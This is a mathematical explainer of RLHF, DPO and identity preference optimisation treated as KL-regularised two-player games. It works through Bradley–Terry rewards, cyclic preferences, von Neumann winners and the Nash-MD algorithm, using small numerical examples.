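# RLHF, DPO and identity preference optimisation as KL-regularised games

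## What do RLHF and DPO optimise?

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), direct preference optimisation (DPO) and identity preference optimisation (IPO) train a language model on human comparisons. A rater reads two responses to the same prompt and marks the better one, and training shifts the model towards the kind of response that raters pick. All three methods also keep the model close to a fixed starting point with a penalty based on the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another.

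Developers apply RLHF and DPO once a model can already predict text and follow instructions. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, divides the later training of a model into instruction tuning, preference tuning and reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers. RLHF and DPO belong to preference tuning. RLHF became widely known through ChatGPT. DPO appeared in May 2023, and developers later used it or a variant of it to train Zephyr-β, Llama 3 Instruct, Tülu 3 and Nemotron 4 340B.

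A separate line of research treats preference training as a game between two policies. Each policy's score is how often raters prefer its responses to the other's. Some researchers have argued that the methods above solve such a game. For DPO, the claim holds under some conditions but not others, and testing it requires stating exactly what each method optimises.

### Policies, preferences and two small examples

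We consider a single prompt with finitely many possible responses. Calandriello, Guo and colleagues (2024) use this setting in *Human Alignment of Large Language Models through Online Preference Optimisation* to simplify the notation, and the ideas extend easily to many prompts.

A policy π is a probability distribution over responses, so π(y) is the probability that the model produces response y. The reference policy π_ref is the fixed starting model, usually the instruction-tuned one, and training penalises the policy for moving away from it. The compared responses are drawn from the sampling distribution μ, which may differ from π_ref.

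The preference probability p(y ≻ y′) is the chance that a rater prefers y to y′. The rater must pick one, so p(y ≻ y′) + p(y′ ≻ y) = 1, and a response compared with itself has probability 0.5. Azar, Rowland and colleagues (2024), in *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences*, treat the randomness as coming from which rater is chosen, so p(y ≻ y′) is the share of raters who would pick y. That share is often well below 1. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, cite two early RLHF studies in which raters agreed with each other 68% and 72% of the time.

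The win rate of a response y against a policy π is the probability that y is preferred to a response y′ drawn from π: p(y ≻ π) = Σ_y′ π(y′) p(y ≻ y′).

Two examples will serve for most of the calculations that follow. Each entry in the tables is the probability that a rater prefers the row's response to the column's, and in both examples the reference policy is uniform. The two-response example has a clear favourite:

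| | y₁ | y₂ |
|---|---|---|
| **y₁** | 0.5 | 0.8 |
| **y₂** | 0.2 | 0.5 |

The cyclic example has none:

| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| **A** | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.4 |
| **B** | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.6 |
| **C** | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.5 |

Most raters prefer A to B, most prefer B to C, and most prefer C to A. This can happen even if every rater is rational, because different majorities can form on different pairs. Against the uniform policy, the win rates are 0.6 for A, 0.5 for C and 0.4 for B, so A does best on average even though most raters prefer C to A.

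### Rewards from comparisons

RLHF turns comparisons into a reward, a single number r(y) for each response. The bridge is the Bradley–Terry model, which dates from a 1952 statistics paper on paired comparisons. It assumes that each response has a positive strength, and that y beats y′ with a probability equal to its share of their combined strength. With the strength written as exp(r(y)), this becomes

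p(y ≻ y′) = exp(r(y)) / (exp(r(y)) + exp(r(y′))) = σ(r(y) − r(y′)),

where σ(z) = 1/(1 + exp(−z)) is the logistic function. Read in the other direction, the log-odds log(p/(1 − p)) of a preference equal the gap between two rewards.

Preference probabilities depend only on the gaps between rewards. Adding the same constant to every reward leaves the probabilities unchanged, so comparisons can never fix the absolute level of r. A stronger restriction is that reward gaps must sum to zero round any loop of responses. The two-response example has only one gap to set, log(0.8/0.2) = log 4 = 1.386, so the model fits exactly. In the cyclic example, the log-odds are 2.197 for A over B, 0.405 for B over C and 0.405 for C over A. These sum to 3.008 rather than zero, so no reward reproduces that table.

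### The two stages of RLHF

The first stage fits the reward. Developers collect N comparisons, each with a preferred response y_w and a rejected response y_l, and choose r to minimise

L(r) = −(1/N) Σ log σ(r(y_w) − r(y_l)).

This is logistic regression, and it finds the r that makes the observed choices as probable as possible under the Bradley–Terry model. In practice, r is a language model with an extra layer that outputs one number. Azar and colleagues note that if raters' preferences follow the Bradley–Terry model, the fitted probabilities converge to the true ones as the data grow.

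The second stage freezes the reward and trains the policy to maximise

J(π) = Σ π(y) r(y) − τ KL(π‖π_ref), where KL(π‖π_ref) = Σ π(y) log(π(y)/π_ref(y)).

The first term is the expected reward. The KL divergence is zero when the two policies are identical and positive otherwise, and infinite if π gives any probability to a response that π_ref never produces. The weight τ > 0 is the temperature (many DPO papers call it β).

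Without the KL penalty, the best policy puts all its probability on the response with the highest reward. Korbak and colleagues stress that the policy would collapse this way even with a perfect reward, since that too has a maximum. They point to losses of fluency and diversity that researchers had observed in translation, summarisation, dialogue and code generation. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), who introduced DPO in *Direct Preference Optimization*, add a second reason for the penalty. The reward model is accurate only near the responses on which developers fitted it, and the penalty keeps the policy in that region.

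The maximum of J has a closed form, and the derivation is short. Divide J by τ and merge the two terms under one logarithm:

J(π)/τ = Σ π(y) log( π_ref(y) exp(r(y)/τ) / π(y) ).

The numerator would be a probability distribution if it summed to one. Let Z = Σ π_ref(y) exp(r(y)/τ) be its actual sum, and define

π⋆(y) = π_ref(y) exp(r(y)/τ) / Z.

Substituting π⋆ into the previous line gives

J(π) = τ log Z − τ KL(π‖π⋆).

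Z does not depend on π, so maximising J means minimising KL(π‖π⋆), which is zero only when π = π⋆. The unique optimal policy is therefore π⋆(y) ∝ π_ref(y) exp(r(y)/τ). *A Quantitative Characterization of Forgetting in Post-Training* (2026) gives the same identity in a form that is useful for checking examples, in which any policy falls short of the maximum of J by exactly τ times its KL divergence from π⋆.

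Korbak and colleagues read the formula as Bayes' rule, where the reference policy is the prior, exp(r(y)/τ) acts as the evidence, and π⋆ is the posterior. Adding a constant to every reward multiplies the numerator and Z by the same factor and leaves π⋆ unchanged, so it does not matter that comparisons do not determine the constant.

For the two-response example, set r(y₁) = log 4 = 1.386 and r(y₂) = 0. With a uniform reference the formula gives y₁ the probability 4^(1/τ) / (4^(1/τ) + 1):

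| Temperature τ | Probability of y₁ | Probability of y₂ |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.94 | 0.06 |
| 1 | 0.80 | 0.20 |
| 2 | 0.67 | 0.33 |

The optimal policy matches the preference probability of 0.8 only because the reference is uniform and τ = 1. The value of J at this optimum is log 2.5 = 0.916. A policy that always answers y₁ gets the full reward of 1.386 minus a KL penalty of log 2, so its J is 0.693. The reference policy gets half that reward on average and has no penalty, so its J is also 0.693. Both are 0.223 below the optimum, which equals the KL divergence of each from π⋆.

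For real text, the formula is impractical to use directly because computing Z means summing over every possible response. RLHF therefore approximates π⋆ by reinforcement learning, usually with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), which samples responses from the current policy, scores them and adjusts the model's parameters.

### From the reward to the DPO loss

Rafailov and colleagues avoid that step by running the formula backwards. Taking logarithms and solving for the reward gives

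r(y) = τ log(π⋆(y)/π_ref(y)) + τ log Z.

This holds for any reward and the policy that is optimal for it. The troublesome term is τ log Z, but it is the same for every response to the prompt, and the Bradley–Terry model uses only differences. In r(y) − r(y′) it cancels:

r(y) − r(y′) = τ log(π⋆(y)/π_ref(y)) − τ log(π⋆(y′)/π_ref(y′)).

It helps to have a symbol for the quantity that τ multiplies. For any policy π, let

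h_π(y, y′) = log(π(y)/π_ref(y)) − log(π(y′)/π_ref(y′)),

which measures how much further π has moved towards y than towards y′, relative to the reference. Under the Bradley–Terry model, then, p(y ≻ y′) = σ(τ h_π⋆(y, y′)). Replacing the reward gap in the first-stage loss by τ h_π, with π now the policy in training, produces the DPO loss:

L_DPO(π) = −(1/N) Σ log σ(τ h_π(y_w, y_l)).

So DPO is the reward-fitting stage of RLHF under a change of variables, with the reward written as τ log(π(y)/π_ref(y)). Fitting this reward gives the policy directly, so DPO needs no second stage. Rafailov and colleagues prove that every reward can be written in this form after adding a suitable constant, as long as π_ref gives every response some probability, so the change of variables doesn't restrict which rewards DPO can express. Whether minimising the DPO loss gives the same policy as RLHF depends on the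 preferences and on which pairs the data cover.

Each gradient step on a comparison raises log π(y_w) and lowers log π(y_l), in proportion to τ σ(−τ h_π(y_w, y_l)). At the start π equals π_ref, so h_π is zero and the σ factor is one half for every pair. When the policy's implied preference for y_w reaches 0.8, the factor has fallen to 0.2. Pairs that the policy ranks the wrong way round get the largest updates.

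The loss depends only on the gap between the two responses, so it does not fix the probability of either one. If only two responses are possible, this makes no difference, because one can become more likely only if the other becomes less likely. Lambert reports that when there are many possible responses, training often lowers the probability of both the preferred and the rejected response, but lowers the rejected one more. The lost probability may go to responses that no rater compared.

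### Which data, and how much

There are really two DPO losses, and claims about "what DPO optimises" do not always specify which. The formula above averages over a finite dataset. The population loss averages over all the comparisons that the sampling distribution and the raters could generate:

E[ −p(y ≻ y′) log σ(τ h_π(y, y′)) ], with y and y′ drawn independently from μ.

Each pair comes up in both orders, so this is half the expected value of the dataset loss and has the same minimiser. The population loss contains the true preference probabilities, whereas a dataset contains only wins and losses. If y₁ beats y₂ with probability 0.8, it wins all of five comparisons with probability 0.8⁵, or about 0.33, and the data then look the same as if the true probability were 1. Azar and colleagues also use 0.8 to make this point, and they propose the IPO loss in response to the overfitting they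 expect. Equivalence theorems for DPO mostly concern the population loss, so a proof that DPO solves some problem may poorly describe training on a small dataset.

The other choice is where the comparisons come from. Offline training uses a fixed set, drawn from a fixed μ before training starts. In Rafailov and colleagues' original recipe, both responses in a pair come from π_ref. Current practice is looser. According to Lambert, the preference data for the open models Olmo 3 and SmolLM3 pair preferred responses from Qwen 3 32B with rejected responses from Qwen 3 0.6B. Such data come from neither a single μ nor the model being trained.

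Online training draws both responses from the current policy, obtains a comparison (often from a model instead of a human rater), updates the policy and repeats. The sampling distribution is now π itself, so it changes with each update. Calandriello and colleagues treat this distribution as fixed within each update, so the gradient ignores how the policy affects which responses are compared. Training then no longer descends one fixed loss, so one looks for a stationary point, a policy at which the expected update is zero. A stationary point of online DPO need not minimise any loss specified in advance.

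RLHF falls on both sides of this division. Its reward model usually learns from a fixed dataset, while its second stage samples responses from the current policy and scores each one with the frozen reward model, without comparing responses. That difference may affect results. Rafailov and colleagues compared DPO with PPO on generating positive film reviews, using a classifier as the true reward, and DPO achieved more reward at every KL distance from the reference. Lambert, reviewing later comparisons, puts reinforcement learning slightly ahead and mentions DPO's reliance on responses from older or different models as one suspected cause.

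### One policy or two

RLHF and DPO both vary only a single policy. In RLHF, each response has a fixed reward that does not depend on what any other policy produces. In DPO, the sampling distribution determines which response pairs enter the loss and how much weight they get, but in offline training this distribution does not change with the policy.

A game differs in that how good a response is depends on the opponent. In the game that Calandriello and colleagues study, two players each choose a policy. A player's payoff is the probability that a rater prefers its response to the opponent's, with a KL penalty on each player for moving away from π_ref. In the cyclic example, C is the best reply to an opponent who always plays A but loses to one who always plays B. The usual solution of a game is a Nash equilibrium, a pair of policies where neither player can gain by changing only its own.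 RLHF and DPO are derived without any opponent or equilibrium. Are the policies they find still solutions of a game, and if so, which one?

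## How can pairwise preferences be turned into a two-player game?

RLHF and DPO both use a reward to obtain a policy. A game can use the preference probabilities directly, so it also works for preferences that no reward can describe.

### Why one reward is not enough

The Bradley–Terry model cannot fit the cyclic example, and replacing the logistic function with another curve would not help. Even a reward that only has to rank the majority's choice higher in every pair would need r(A) > r(B), r(B) > r(C) and r(C) > r(A), which no three numbers can satisfy.

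Developers can still fit a reward to such data. Munos, Valko and colleagues (2024), in *Nash Learning from Human Feedback*, prove that the best-fitting Bradley–Terry reward reproduces each response's win rate against the sampling distribution μ, but not necessarily the pairwise preference probabilities that make up that rate. With μ uniform, the fitted rewards in the cyclic example are about 0.417 for A, 0 for C and −0.417 for B. Under these rewards, raters would prefer A to C, and C to B, 60% of the time. The true figure is 40% in both cases, so the fitted reward gets two of the three majorities backwards. A different μ would give different reward gaps.

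Munos and colleagues show that raters with consistent individual rankings can form a cycle as a group. One rater ranks three responses y₃, y₁, y₂ from best to worst, another ranks them y₂, y₃, y₁, and a third y₁, y₂, y₃. Two of the three then prefer y₁ to y₂, two prefer y₂ to y₃, and two prefer y₃ to y₁. The preferences in the cyclic example with A, B and C are slightly too strong to come from fixed rankings alone. A ranking can agree with at most two of "A over B", "B over C" and "C over A", so the three probabilities could sum to at most 2. They sum to 2.1, so at least a tenth of the raters would have to hold cyclic preferences themselves.

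Munos and colleagues train a preference model instead of a reward model. It takes two responses as input and outputs p(y ≻ y′). With unlimited data and a flexible enough model, it learns the true probability for every pair that the data cover, regardless of how often each pair appears. On human-rated summaries, their preference model matched the raters' choices on about 78% of test pairs, compared with 76% for a reward model of the same size. The gain is small, so a single score captured most of what raters wanted from those summaries.

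### The von Neumann winner

A table of preference probabilities does not determine which policy is best. Researchers had met this problem earlier in dueling bandits, where a learner repeatedly picks two actions and sees only which one wins. A search engine does this when it mixes two rankings of the same documents and observes which ranking's results the user clicks more. Most work assumed a Condorcet winner, an action that beats each of the others more than half the time, but the cyclic example has no such winner.

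Dudík, Hofmann and colleagues (2015), in *Contextual Dueling Bandits*, proposed choosing at random instead. Their von Neumann winner is a policy that wins at least half its comparisons against every response y:

Σ_y′ π(y′) p(y′ ≻ y) ≥ 1/2.

It then wins at least half against every policy too, since a policy is a weighted average of responses.

Such a policy always exists. Consider a game in which two players choose policies π and π′, and the first receives

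p(π ≻ π′) = Σ_y Σ_y′ π(y) π′(y′) p(y ≻ y′).

The first player receives p(π ≻ π′) and the second receives 1 − p(π ≻ π′), so the payoffs always sum to 1. By von Neumann's minimax theorem, each player can guarantee a certain payoff whatever the other does, and the two guarantees also sum to 1. Since the game is symmetric, each guarantee must be 1/2. A policy that guarantees a payoff of 1/2 is a von Neumann winner, and any two such policies form a Nash equilibrium. If there is a Condorcet winner, the equilibrium policy puts all its probability on that response, as it does on y₁ in the two-response example.

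Another option is to choose the Borda winner, the response with the highest win rate against an opponent that picks uniformly from the list. In the cyclic example this is A. Dudík and colleagues object that adding identical copies of a response can change the Borda winner. If the list contains five copies of C, A's win rate falls to 0.486 and B's rises to 0.514, making B the Borda winner. The von Neumann winner simply divides C's probability among the copies.

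### Solving the cyclic example without a penalty

The equilibrium gives (A, B, C) the probabilities (1/6, 1/6, 2/3). Substituting these into the win rates confirms it:

p(A ≻ π) = 0.5 × 1/6 + 0.9 × 1/6 + 0.4 × 2/3 = 0.5
p(B ≻ π) = 0.1 × 1/6 + 0.5 × 1/6 + 0.6 × 2/3 = 0.5
p(C ≻ π) = 0.6 × 1/6 + 0.4 × 1/6 + 0.5 × 2/3 = 0.5

No response beats π, so no opponent can gain by switching to another policy.

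C may seem an odd favourite, since it loses to B and beats A only narrowly. Its large share comes from A's strength against B. Measured from an even split, A beats B by 0.4, while B beats C and C beats A by only 0.1 each. For A to have a win rate of exactly one half, its gains against B must cancel its losses to C:

0.4 π(B) = 0.1 π(C).

So C must be four times as common as B. The same calculation for B gives 0.1 π(C) = 0.4 π(A), so C must also be four times as common as A. Only C beats A, and only narrowly, so the policy must play C often. If C were any rarer, A would win more than half the time and an opponent could exploit the policy by always playing A. B still needs a share because only B beats C.

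### Adding the reference policy

Munos and colleagues carried this idea over to language models under the name Nash learning from human feedback, and added the KL penalty. In the regularised preference game, a player who chooses π against an opponent's π′ receives

U(π, π′) = p(π ≻ π′) − τ KL(π‖π_ref) + τ KL(π′‖π_ref).

The last term increases a player's payoff as the opponent's policy gets further from the reference policy. It is there so that the two payoffs still sum to 1 and the theory of constant-sum games still applies. A player cannot influence that term, so it doesn't affect which policy is the best reply.

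The case for the penalty is the same as in RLHF, with a preference model in place of the reward model. Tang, Yoon and colleagues (*RSPO*, 2026) point out that most methods that train a model against itself omit an explicit penalty of this kind. They warn that such training can exploit the preference model's errors, especially when that model is small. PairRM, a preference model that researchers often use, has only 0.4 billion parameters.

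*Provably Efficient Regularized Online RLHF with Generalized Bilinear Preferences* (Lee, Hong and colleagues, 2026) traces penalised games to the quantal response equilibrium, which Richard McKelvey and Thomas Palfrey introduced in 1995. In that model, players choose better actions more often but don't always choose the best one.

### The fixed-point condition

Suppose the opponent's policy π′ is fixed. The part of the payoff that the player can influence is

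Σ π(y) p(y ≻ π′) − τ KL(π‖π_ref).

This is the RLHF objective with the win rate p(y ≻ π′) as the reward. The closed form for RLHF therefore gives the best reply, and there is only one: it is proportional to π_ref(y) exp(p(y ≻ π′)/τ). In a symmetric equilibrium both players use the same policy, so π′ = π and

π(y) ∝ π_ref(y) exp(p(y ≻ π)/τ).

Conversely, any policy that satisfies this condition is the best reply to itself, so two players who both use it are in equilibrium.

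Because U is concave in π and convex in π′, Munos and colleagues can use a general form of the minimax theorem to prove that an equilibrium exists. Any equilibrium must also be symmetric. If (π, π′) is an equilibrium, so is (π′, π), because swapping the players leaves the game unchanged. In a constant-sum game, any equilibrium policy for one player can be paired with any equilibrium policy for the other, so (π, π) is also an equilibrium. Both π and π′ are then best replies to π, and since there is only one best reply, π′ = π.

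Uniqueness comes from the fact that p(y ≻ y′) and p(y′ ≻ y) sum to 1. Suppose two policies π and ρ both satisfy the fixed-point condition, and let d(y) = π(y) − ρ(y). Taking logarithms and subtracting one condition from the other gives

τ log(π(y)/ρ(y)) = Σ_y′ d(y′) p(y ≻ y′) + constant.

Multiplying by d(y) and summing over y removes the constant, because d sums to zero, and turns the left side into τ KL(π‖ρ) + τ KL(ρ‖π). The double sum on the right contains each pair of responses in both orders, and the two preference probabilities sum to 1, so the right side equals ½(Σ d(y))², which is zero. Both divergences must therefore be zero, so π = ρ. The uniqueness proof of Munos and colleagues uses the same cancellation.

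When both players use the equilibrium policy, their penalties cancel and each receives 1/2. Lee and colleagues show that this value is the same for any strongly convex penalty, although the exponential formula above is specific to KL. In *Proximal Point Nash Learning from Human Feedback*, Tiapkin, Calandriello and colleagues (2025) call the equilibrium policy a regularised von Neumann winner. They measure how far another policy is from it by the exploitability gap, which is 1/2 minus the lowest payoff that policy gets against any opponent.

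### A policy on both sides

In RLHF, the closed form gives the optimal policy directly because the reward is fixed in advance, but in the game the formula uses win rates that depend on the policy being solved for.

With two responses this makes no difference. In the example, p(y₁ ≻ π) exceeds p(y₂ ≻ π) by 0.3 whatever π is, so the equilibrium probability of y₁ is σ(0.3/τ), which is 0.574 at τ = 1 and 0.953 at τ = 0.1.

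With three responses, it matters which policy the win rates are measured against. In the cyclic example at τ = 0.1, using the win rates against the uniform reference policy as the reward gives a new policy of (A, B, C) = (0.665, 0.090, 0.245). But C beats A, so C has the highest win rate against this new policy, 0.558. Using the new win rates as the reward shifts the weight to C, and the next round shifts some of it to B. Repeating this update at τ = 0.1 makes the policy spiral slowly in to the equilibrium, but at τ = 0.05 the policy spirals away, even if it starts close to the equilibrium.

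The equilibrium at τ = 0.1 is about (0.387, 0.129, 0.484). With a uniform reference, the check is to calculate exp(p(y ≻ π)/τ) for each response and divide by the total:

| Response | π(y) | p(y ≻ π) | exp(p(y ≻ π)/τ) | Share of total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.387 | 0.503 | 153.4 | 0.387 |
| B | 0.129 | 0.394 | 51.3 | 0.129 |
| C | 0.484 | 0.526 | 192.0 | 0.484 |

The last column matches the first column of probabilities. The penalty pulls C down from 2/3 towards the reference value of 1/3. C beats A, so A rises well above 1/6 when C is less likely. B loses badly to A, so it falls below 1/6 even though the reference policy gives it 1/3.

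The win rates no longer all equal one half. A policy that always answers C would beat the equilibrium policy 52.6% of the time, so the solution to the regularised game can lose to a policy further from the reference. But the penalty for always answering C would be 0.1 × log 3 = 0.110, compared with 0.012 for the equilibrium policy. The payoff for always answering C is therefore about 0.526 − 0.110 + 0.012 = 0.43, less than the 0.5 from copying the equilibrium policy.

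### Nash-MD

Munos and colleagues introduced an algorithm, Nash-MD, that reaches the equilibrium without the outward spiral. The name refers to mirror descent, a family of methods that improve a policy in small steps and use a divergence such as KL to limit each one. Let π_t be the current policy and η the step size. Nash-MD first forms a geometric mixture of the current and reference policies,

m_t(y) ∝ π_t(y)^(1−ητ) π_ref(y)^(ητ),

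and then uses this mixture as both the opponent and the starting point for the update:

π_{t+1}(y) ∝ m_t(y) exp(η p(y ≻ m_t)).

Standard mirror descent would start from the same mixture but measure win rates against π_t. Its policies can circle the equilibrium, and the usual guarantee covers only their average. Averaging is costly for language models because it means storing many past versions. Nash-MD's guarantee covers the latest policy. Writing π⋆ for the equilibrium policy, Munos and colleagues prove that

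KL(π⋆‖π_{t+1}) ≤ (1 − ητ) KL(π⋆‖π_t) + 2η².

The proof depends on the mixture. In the bound on the distance after a step, the terms from the mixture's KL penalty combine with the win rate to give η(1/2 − U(π⋆, m_t)). The equilibrium policy receives at least 1/2 against any opponent, so this quantity is never positive and can be dropped. The distance after a step is then at most 1 − ητ times the previous distance, plus a small error of 2η². If the step size falls as η_t = 2/(τ(t + 2)), the distance after T steps is at most 8/(τ²(T + 1)).

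In the cyclic example with τ = 0.1, the first step from the reference policy gives (0.665, 0.090, 0.245), the best reply to the reference. The next three steps give (0.594, 0.077, 0.330), (0.533, 0.075, 0.392) and (0.491, 0.078, 0.431). The KL divergence from the equilibrium policy to the last of these is about 0.03. The theorem's bound is much looser and guarantees a divergence of 0.01 only after about 80,000 steps. The bound does not depend on the number of responses or on how small the reference probabilities get, which matters for text, where most possible responses are extremely unlikely.

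Sampling whole responses from the geometric mixture is impractical for language models, for the same reason that computing Z is impractical in RLHF. Munos and colleagues therefore mix the two models' predictions for each token (a word or part of a word), which produces a somewhat different distribution. They also replace ητ with a fixed mixing weight β and update the policy by gradient steps. Setting β = 0 trains the policy against itself, and β = 1 trains it against the reference.

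A fixed β changes the destination. Calandriello and colleagues show that training then stops at a policy satisfying π(y) ∝ π_ref(y) exp(p(y ≻ m)/τ), where m ∝ π^(1−β) π_ref^β. This policy is the best reply to the mixture m, and generally not to itself. Raising both sides to the power 1 − β and multiplying by π_ref^β gives

m(y) ∝ π_ref(y) exp((1 − β) p(y ≻ m)/τ),

which is the fixed-point condition for m at the higher temperature τ/(1 − β). The mixture therefore solves the game with a somewhat stronger penalty. At β = 0.125 the temperature is about 14% higher.

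In the summarisation experiments of Munos and colleagues, values of β between 0.125 and 0.375 worked best. PaLM 2, a larger language model used as the judge, preferred summaries from the model trained with β = 0.125 to those from a model trained against itself 59% of the time, and to those from a model trained against the reference 84% of the time. It also preferred them to an RLHF model's summaries 60% of the time, but the researchers do not claim that their approach is better than RLHF. The RLHF model learned from a reward model and the others from a preference model, so this comparison does not isolate the effect of the game.

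## In what sense is RLHF a game?

In the regularised preference game, a player's payoff is the probability that a rater prefers its response to the opponent's. RLHF uses a reward instead. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the difference between two responses' rewards equals the log-odds that a rater prefers the first to the second. If the game's payoff is these log-odds, the RLHF policy solves the game, but each player's best policy then doesn't depend on the opponent's.

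### A payoff and an opponent

Azar and colleagues place RLHF and IPO in one family, which they call Ψ-preference optimisation (ΨPO). Ψ is any non-decreasing function of the preference probability, and the policy maximises

Σ_y Σ_y′ π(y) μ(y′) Ψ(p(y ≻ y′)) − τ KL(π‖π_ref).

The policy supplies y and the sampling distribution μ supplies y′, so μ acts as an opponent that never changes. Each response therefore has a fixed average payoff,

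g(y) = Σ_y′ μ(y′) Ψ(p(y ≻ y′)),

which plays the part of the reward in RLHF. The closed form carries over, and the optimal policy is proportional to π_ref(y) exp(g(y)/τ).

With the identity, Ψ(q) = q, the average payoff g(y) is the win rate against μ, which is the objective behind IPO. The other important choice is the logit, Ψ(q) = log(q/(1 − q)). Around q = 0.5 the two differ mainly in scale, since the logit rises about four times as fast, but the logit gets much steeper near 0 and 1. Raising a preference probability from 0.9 to 0.99 adds 2.40 to the logit, as much as raising it from 0.5 to 0.917. The logit also has no upper limit, which Azar and colleagues blame for DPO's tendency to overfit.

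Zhang and Ranganath (2025) show in *Preference learning made easy* that only the average of a strictly increasing function of p, the preference probability, meets two requirements for scoring a policy. First, when one fixed response is compared with another, the score must rise with p. Second, when the policy, opponent or prompt is a mixture, the score must be the weighted average of the scores for the mixture's components. Apart from the KL penalty, this leaves only the function and the opponent to choose.

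RLHF corresponds to the logit. If the Bradley–Terry model holds, the log-odds of y over y′ are r(y) − r(y′), so

g(y) = r(y) − Σ_y′ μ(y′) r(y′).

The last term, the opponent's average reward, is the same for every y, so it does not affect which policy is best. For any μ, the objective is the RLHF objective J(π) minus a constant.

### Letting the opponent learn

Shi, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Fundamental Limits of Game-Theoretic LLM Alignment*, replace μ with a second player who chooses a policy π′ to minimise the first player's payoff. Their game has no KL penalty. With a penalty on each player, as in the regularised preference game, the first player receives

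U_Ψ(π, π′) = Σ_y Σ_y′ π(y) π′(y′) Ψ(p(y ≻ y′)) − τ KL(π‖π_ref) + τ KL(π′‖π_ref).

The identity gives the regularised preference game, and the logit gives the game with logit payoff. The logit payoffs are finite only if every preference probability is strictly between 0 and 1. Log-odds change sign when the two responses swap places, so the players' payoffs sum to 0. The earlier arguments rely only on a constant sum and the KL penalty, so they still apply, and the game has a unique, symmetric equilibrium at which each player receives 0.

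Now suppose the Bradley–Terry model holds. The double sum splits into the first player's average reward minus the second's, and each penalty joins the reward of the player who pays it:

U_logit(π, π′) = [Σ π(y) r(y) − τ KL(π‖π_ref)] − [Σ π′(y) r(y) − τ KL(π′‖π_ref)] = J(π) − J(π′).

The first player controls only J(π) and the second only J(π′), so each does best by maximising J, whatever the other does. This makes the RLHF policy π⋆ a dominant strategy, and the only one, because J has a single maximum. Ye, Xiong and colleagues (2024) had already noted in *Online Iterative Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with General Preference Model* that the penalised game separates into two independent reward problems in this case.

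The formula for J's shortfall from its maximum makes the result more precise:

U_logit(π, π′) = τ KL(π′‖π⋆) − τ KL(π‖π⋆).

The player whose policy is closer in KL divergence to the RLHF policy π⋆ gets the higher payoff. The worst opponent for any policy π is π⋆, against which π gets a payoff of −τ KL(π‖π⋆). So the most an opponent can gain against a policy equals that policy's shortfall from the optimum in ordinary RLHF.

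In the two-response example at τ = 1, π⋆ has a payoff of 0.223 against a policy that always answers y₁. This payoff is positive even though raters prefer y₁, because the policy that always answers y₁ has a much larger KL penalty.

### A game without strategy

This is a two-player game with an equilibrium, but each player's best strategy doesn't depend on what the other does. *Open-ended Learning in Symmetric Zero-sum Games* (2019) calls a game transitive if its payoff is a difference between two ratings, and observes that training against any fixed opponent then leads to the same solution. RLHF drops the opponent altogether. Sampling an opponent's response and subtracting its reward would change the noise in the training updates but not their average.

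With the logit payoff, the opponent is irrelevant only if preferences follow the Bradley–Terry model. Let w(y, y′) be the log-odds of y over y′, and suppose that the best reply is the same against every opponent. The best reply to an opponent who always answers z is proportional to π_ref(y) exp(w(y, z)/τ). If π_ref gives every response some probability, then w(y, z) − w(y′, z) must be the same for every z. At z = y′ this difference is w(y, y′), because a response has log-odds of zero against itself. It must therefore equal the difference at any fixed response z₀, so w(y, y′) = r(y) − r(y′) with the reward r(y) = w(y, z₀). *Disc Game Dynamics* (2025) proves a related result for games played with continuous traits. If learning ignores the opponent and a connectedness condition holds, then the game is transitive.

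With the identity payoff, however, the best reply in the KL-regularised preference game can depend on the opponent even when a Bradley–Terry reward fits the preferences exactly. Munos and colleagues give an example with three responses whose rewards are log 9, log 2 and 0. Against an opponent who always gives the lowest-reward response, the highest-reward response wins 90% of the time and the middle one 67%, a lead of 23 percentage points. Against an opponent who always gives the middle response, the lead is 32 points. In log-odds, the lead is 1.50 in both cases. Under the KL penalty, the probability each response should get depends on the size of the lead in payoff, so the best reply under the identity payoff differs between the two opponents.

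Without a penalty, the size of the lead does not matter under the Bradley–Terry model. Zhang and Ranganath prove that every strictly increasing payoff then has the same solution, which also has the highest possible win rate against every opponent. With a penalty, different payoffs can have different solutions. In the two-response example at τ = 1, the probability of y₁ is 0.8 with the logit payoff and 0.574 with the identity payoff. The difference in this example is only one of scale, since the identity payoff would also give 0.8 at τ = 0.216.

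Changing the temperature cannot always remove the disagreement between reward and win rate. In their three-response example, Munos and colleagues consider only policies that give the worst response exactly twice the probability of the best. Among these, giving the worst response with probability 2/3 and the best with probability 1/3 has the highest average reward, 0.732, against 0.693 for always giving the middle response. But raters slightly prefer the middle response, choosing it over that mixture 50 times in 99. Munos and colleagues add that a strong KL penalty on part of the choice can have nearly the same effect as the constraint.

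A learning opponent can also help in practice when the theory gives the same solution for any opponent. With the identity payoff, a policy that leads its opponent by 5 units of reward wins 99.3% of the time, and another unit of reward adds only 0.4 percentage points. *Open-ended Learning in Symmetric Zero-sum Games* describes how the training signal vanishes against a much weaker opponent for this reason. An opponent that improves alongside the policy keeps the win rate near one half, where a gain in reward changes it most. The logit payoff does not have this problem if the log-odds are known exactly.

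### What a cycle adds

Outside the Bradley–Terry model, the opponent matters under the logit payoff too. *Principal Trade-off Analysis* (2022) describes how to split any table of pairwise advantages into a transitive part, which comes from ratings, and a cyclic part. The advantage there can be either the log-odds or the win probability minus one half.

In the cyclic example, each response's rating is its average log-odds against a uniform opponent, which is 0.597 for A, 0 for C and −0.597 for B. Subtracting the rating gaps leaves a cyclic part, an advantage of about 1.0 for A over B, B over C and C over A. This part cancels against a uniform opponent because each response gains as much against one rival as it loses to the other. ΨPO with a uniform μ therefore depends only on the ratings, and A comes out best. Once the opponent favours A, the cyclic part no longer cancels, and C becomes a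 better reply.

Without a penalty, the break-even condition for A, now in log-odds, is

2.197 π(B) = 0.405 π(C).

Together with the matching condition for B, this makes C 5.42 times as common as A or B, instead of 4 times. The equilibrium for (A, B, C) is therefore (0.135, 0.135, 0.730), compared with (1/6, 1/6, 2/3) for the identity payoff. The logit puts more weight on A's 90% win rate over B, so the policy needs more C to counter A. This is slightly too much C in terms of ordinary win rates, because a policy that always answers B would beat the logit equilibrium 51.9% of the time.

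The gap grows as preferences approach certainty. If raters preferred A to B 99% of the time, C's share would be 0.710 with the identity and 0.850 with the logit. As that preference approaches 100%, the identity share approaches 0.714 and the logit share approaches 1.

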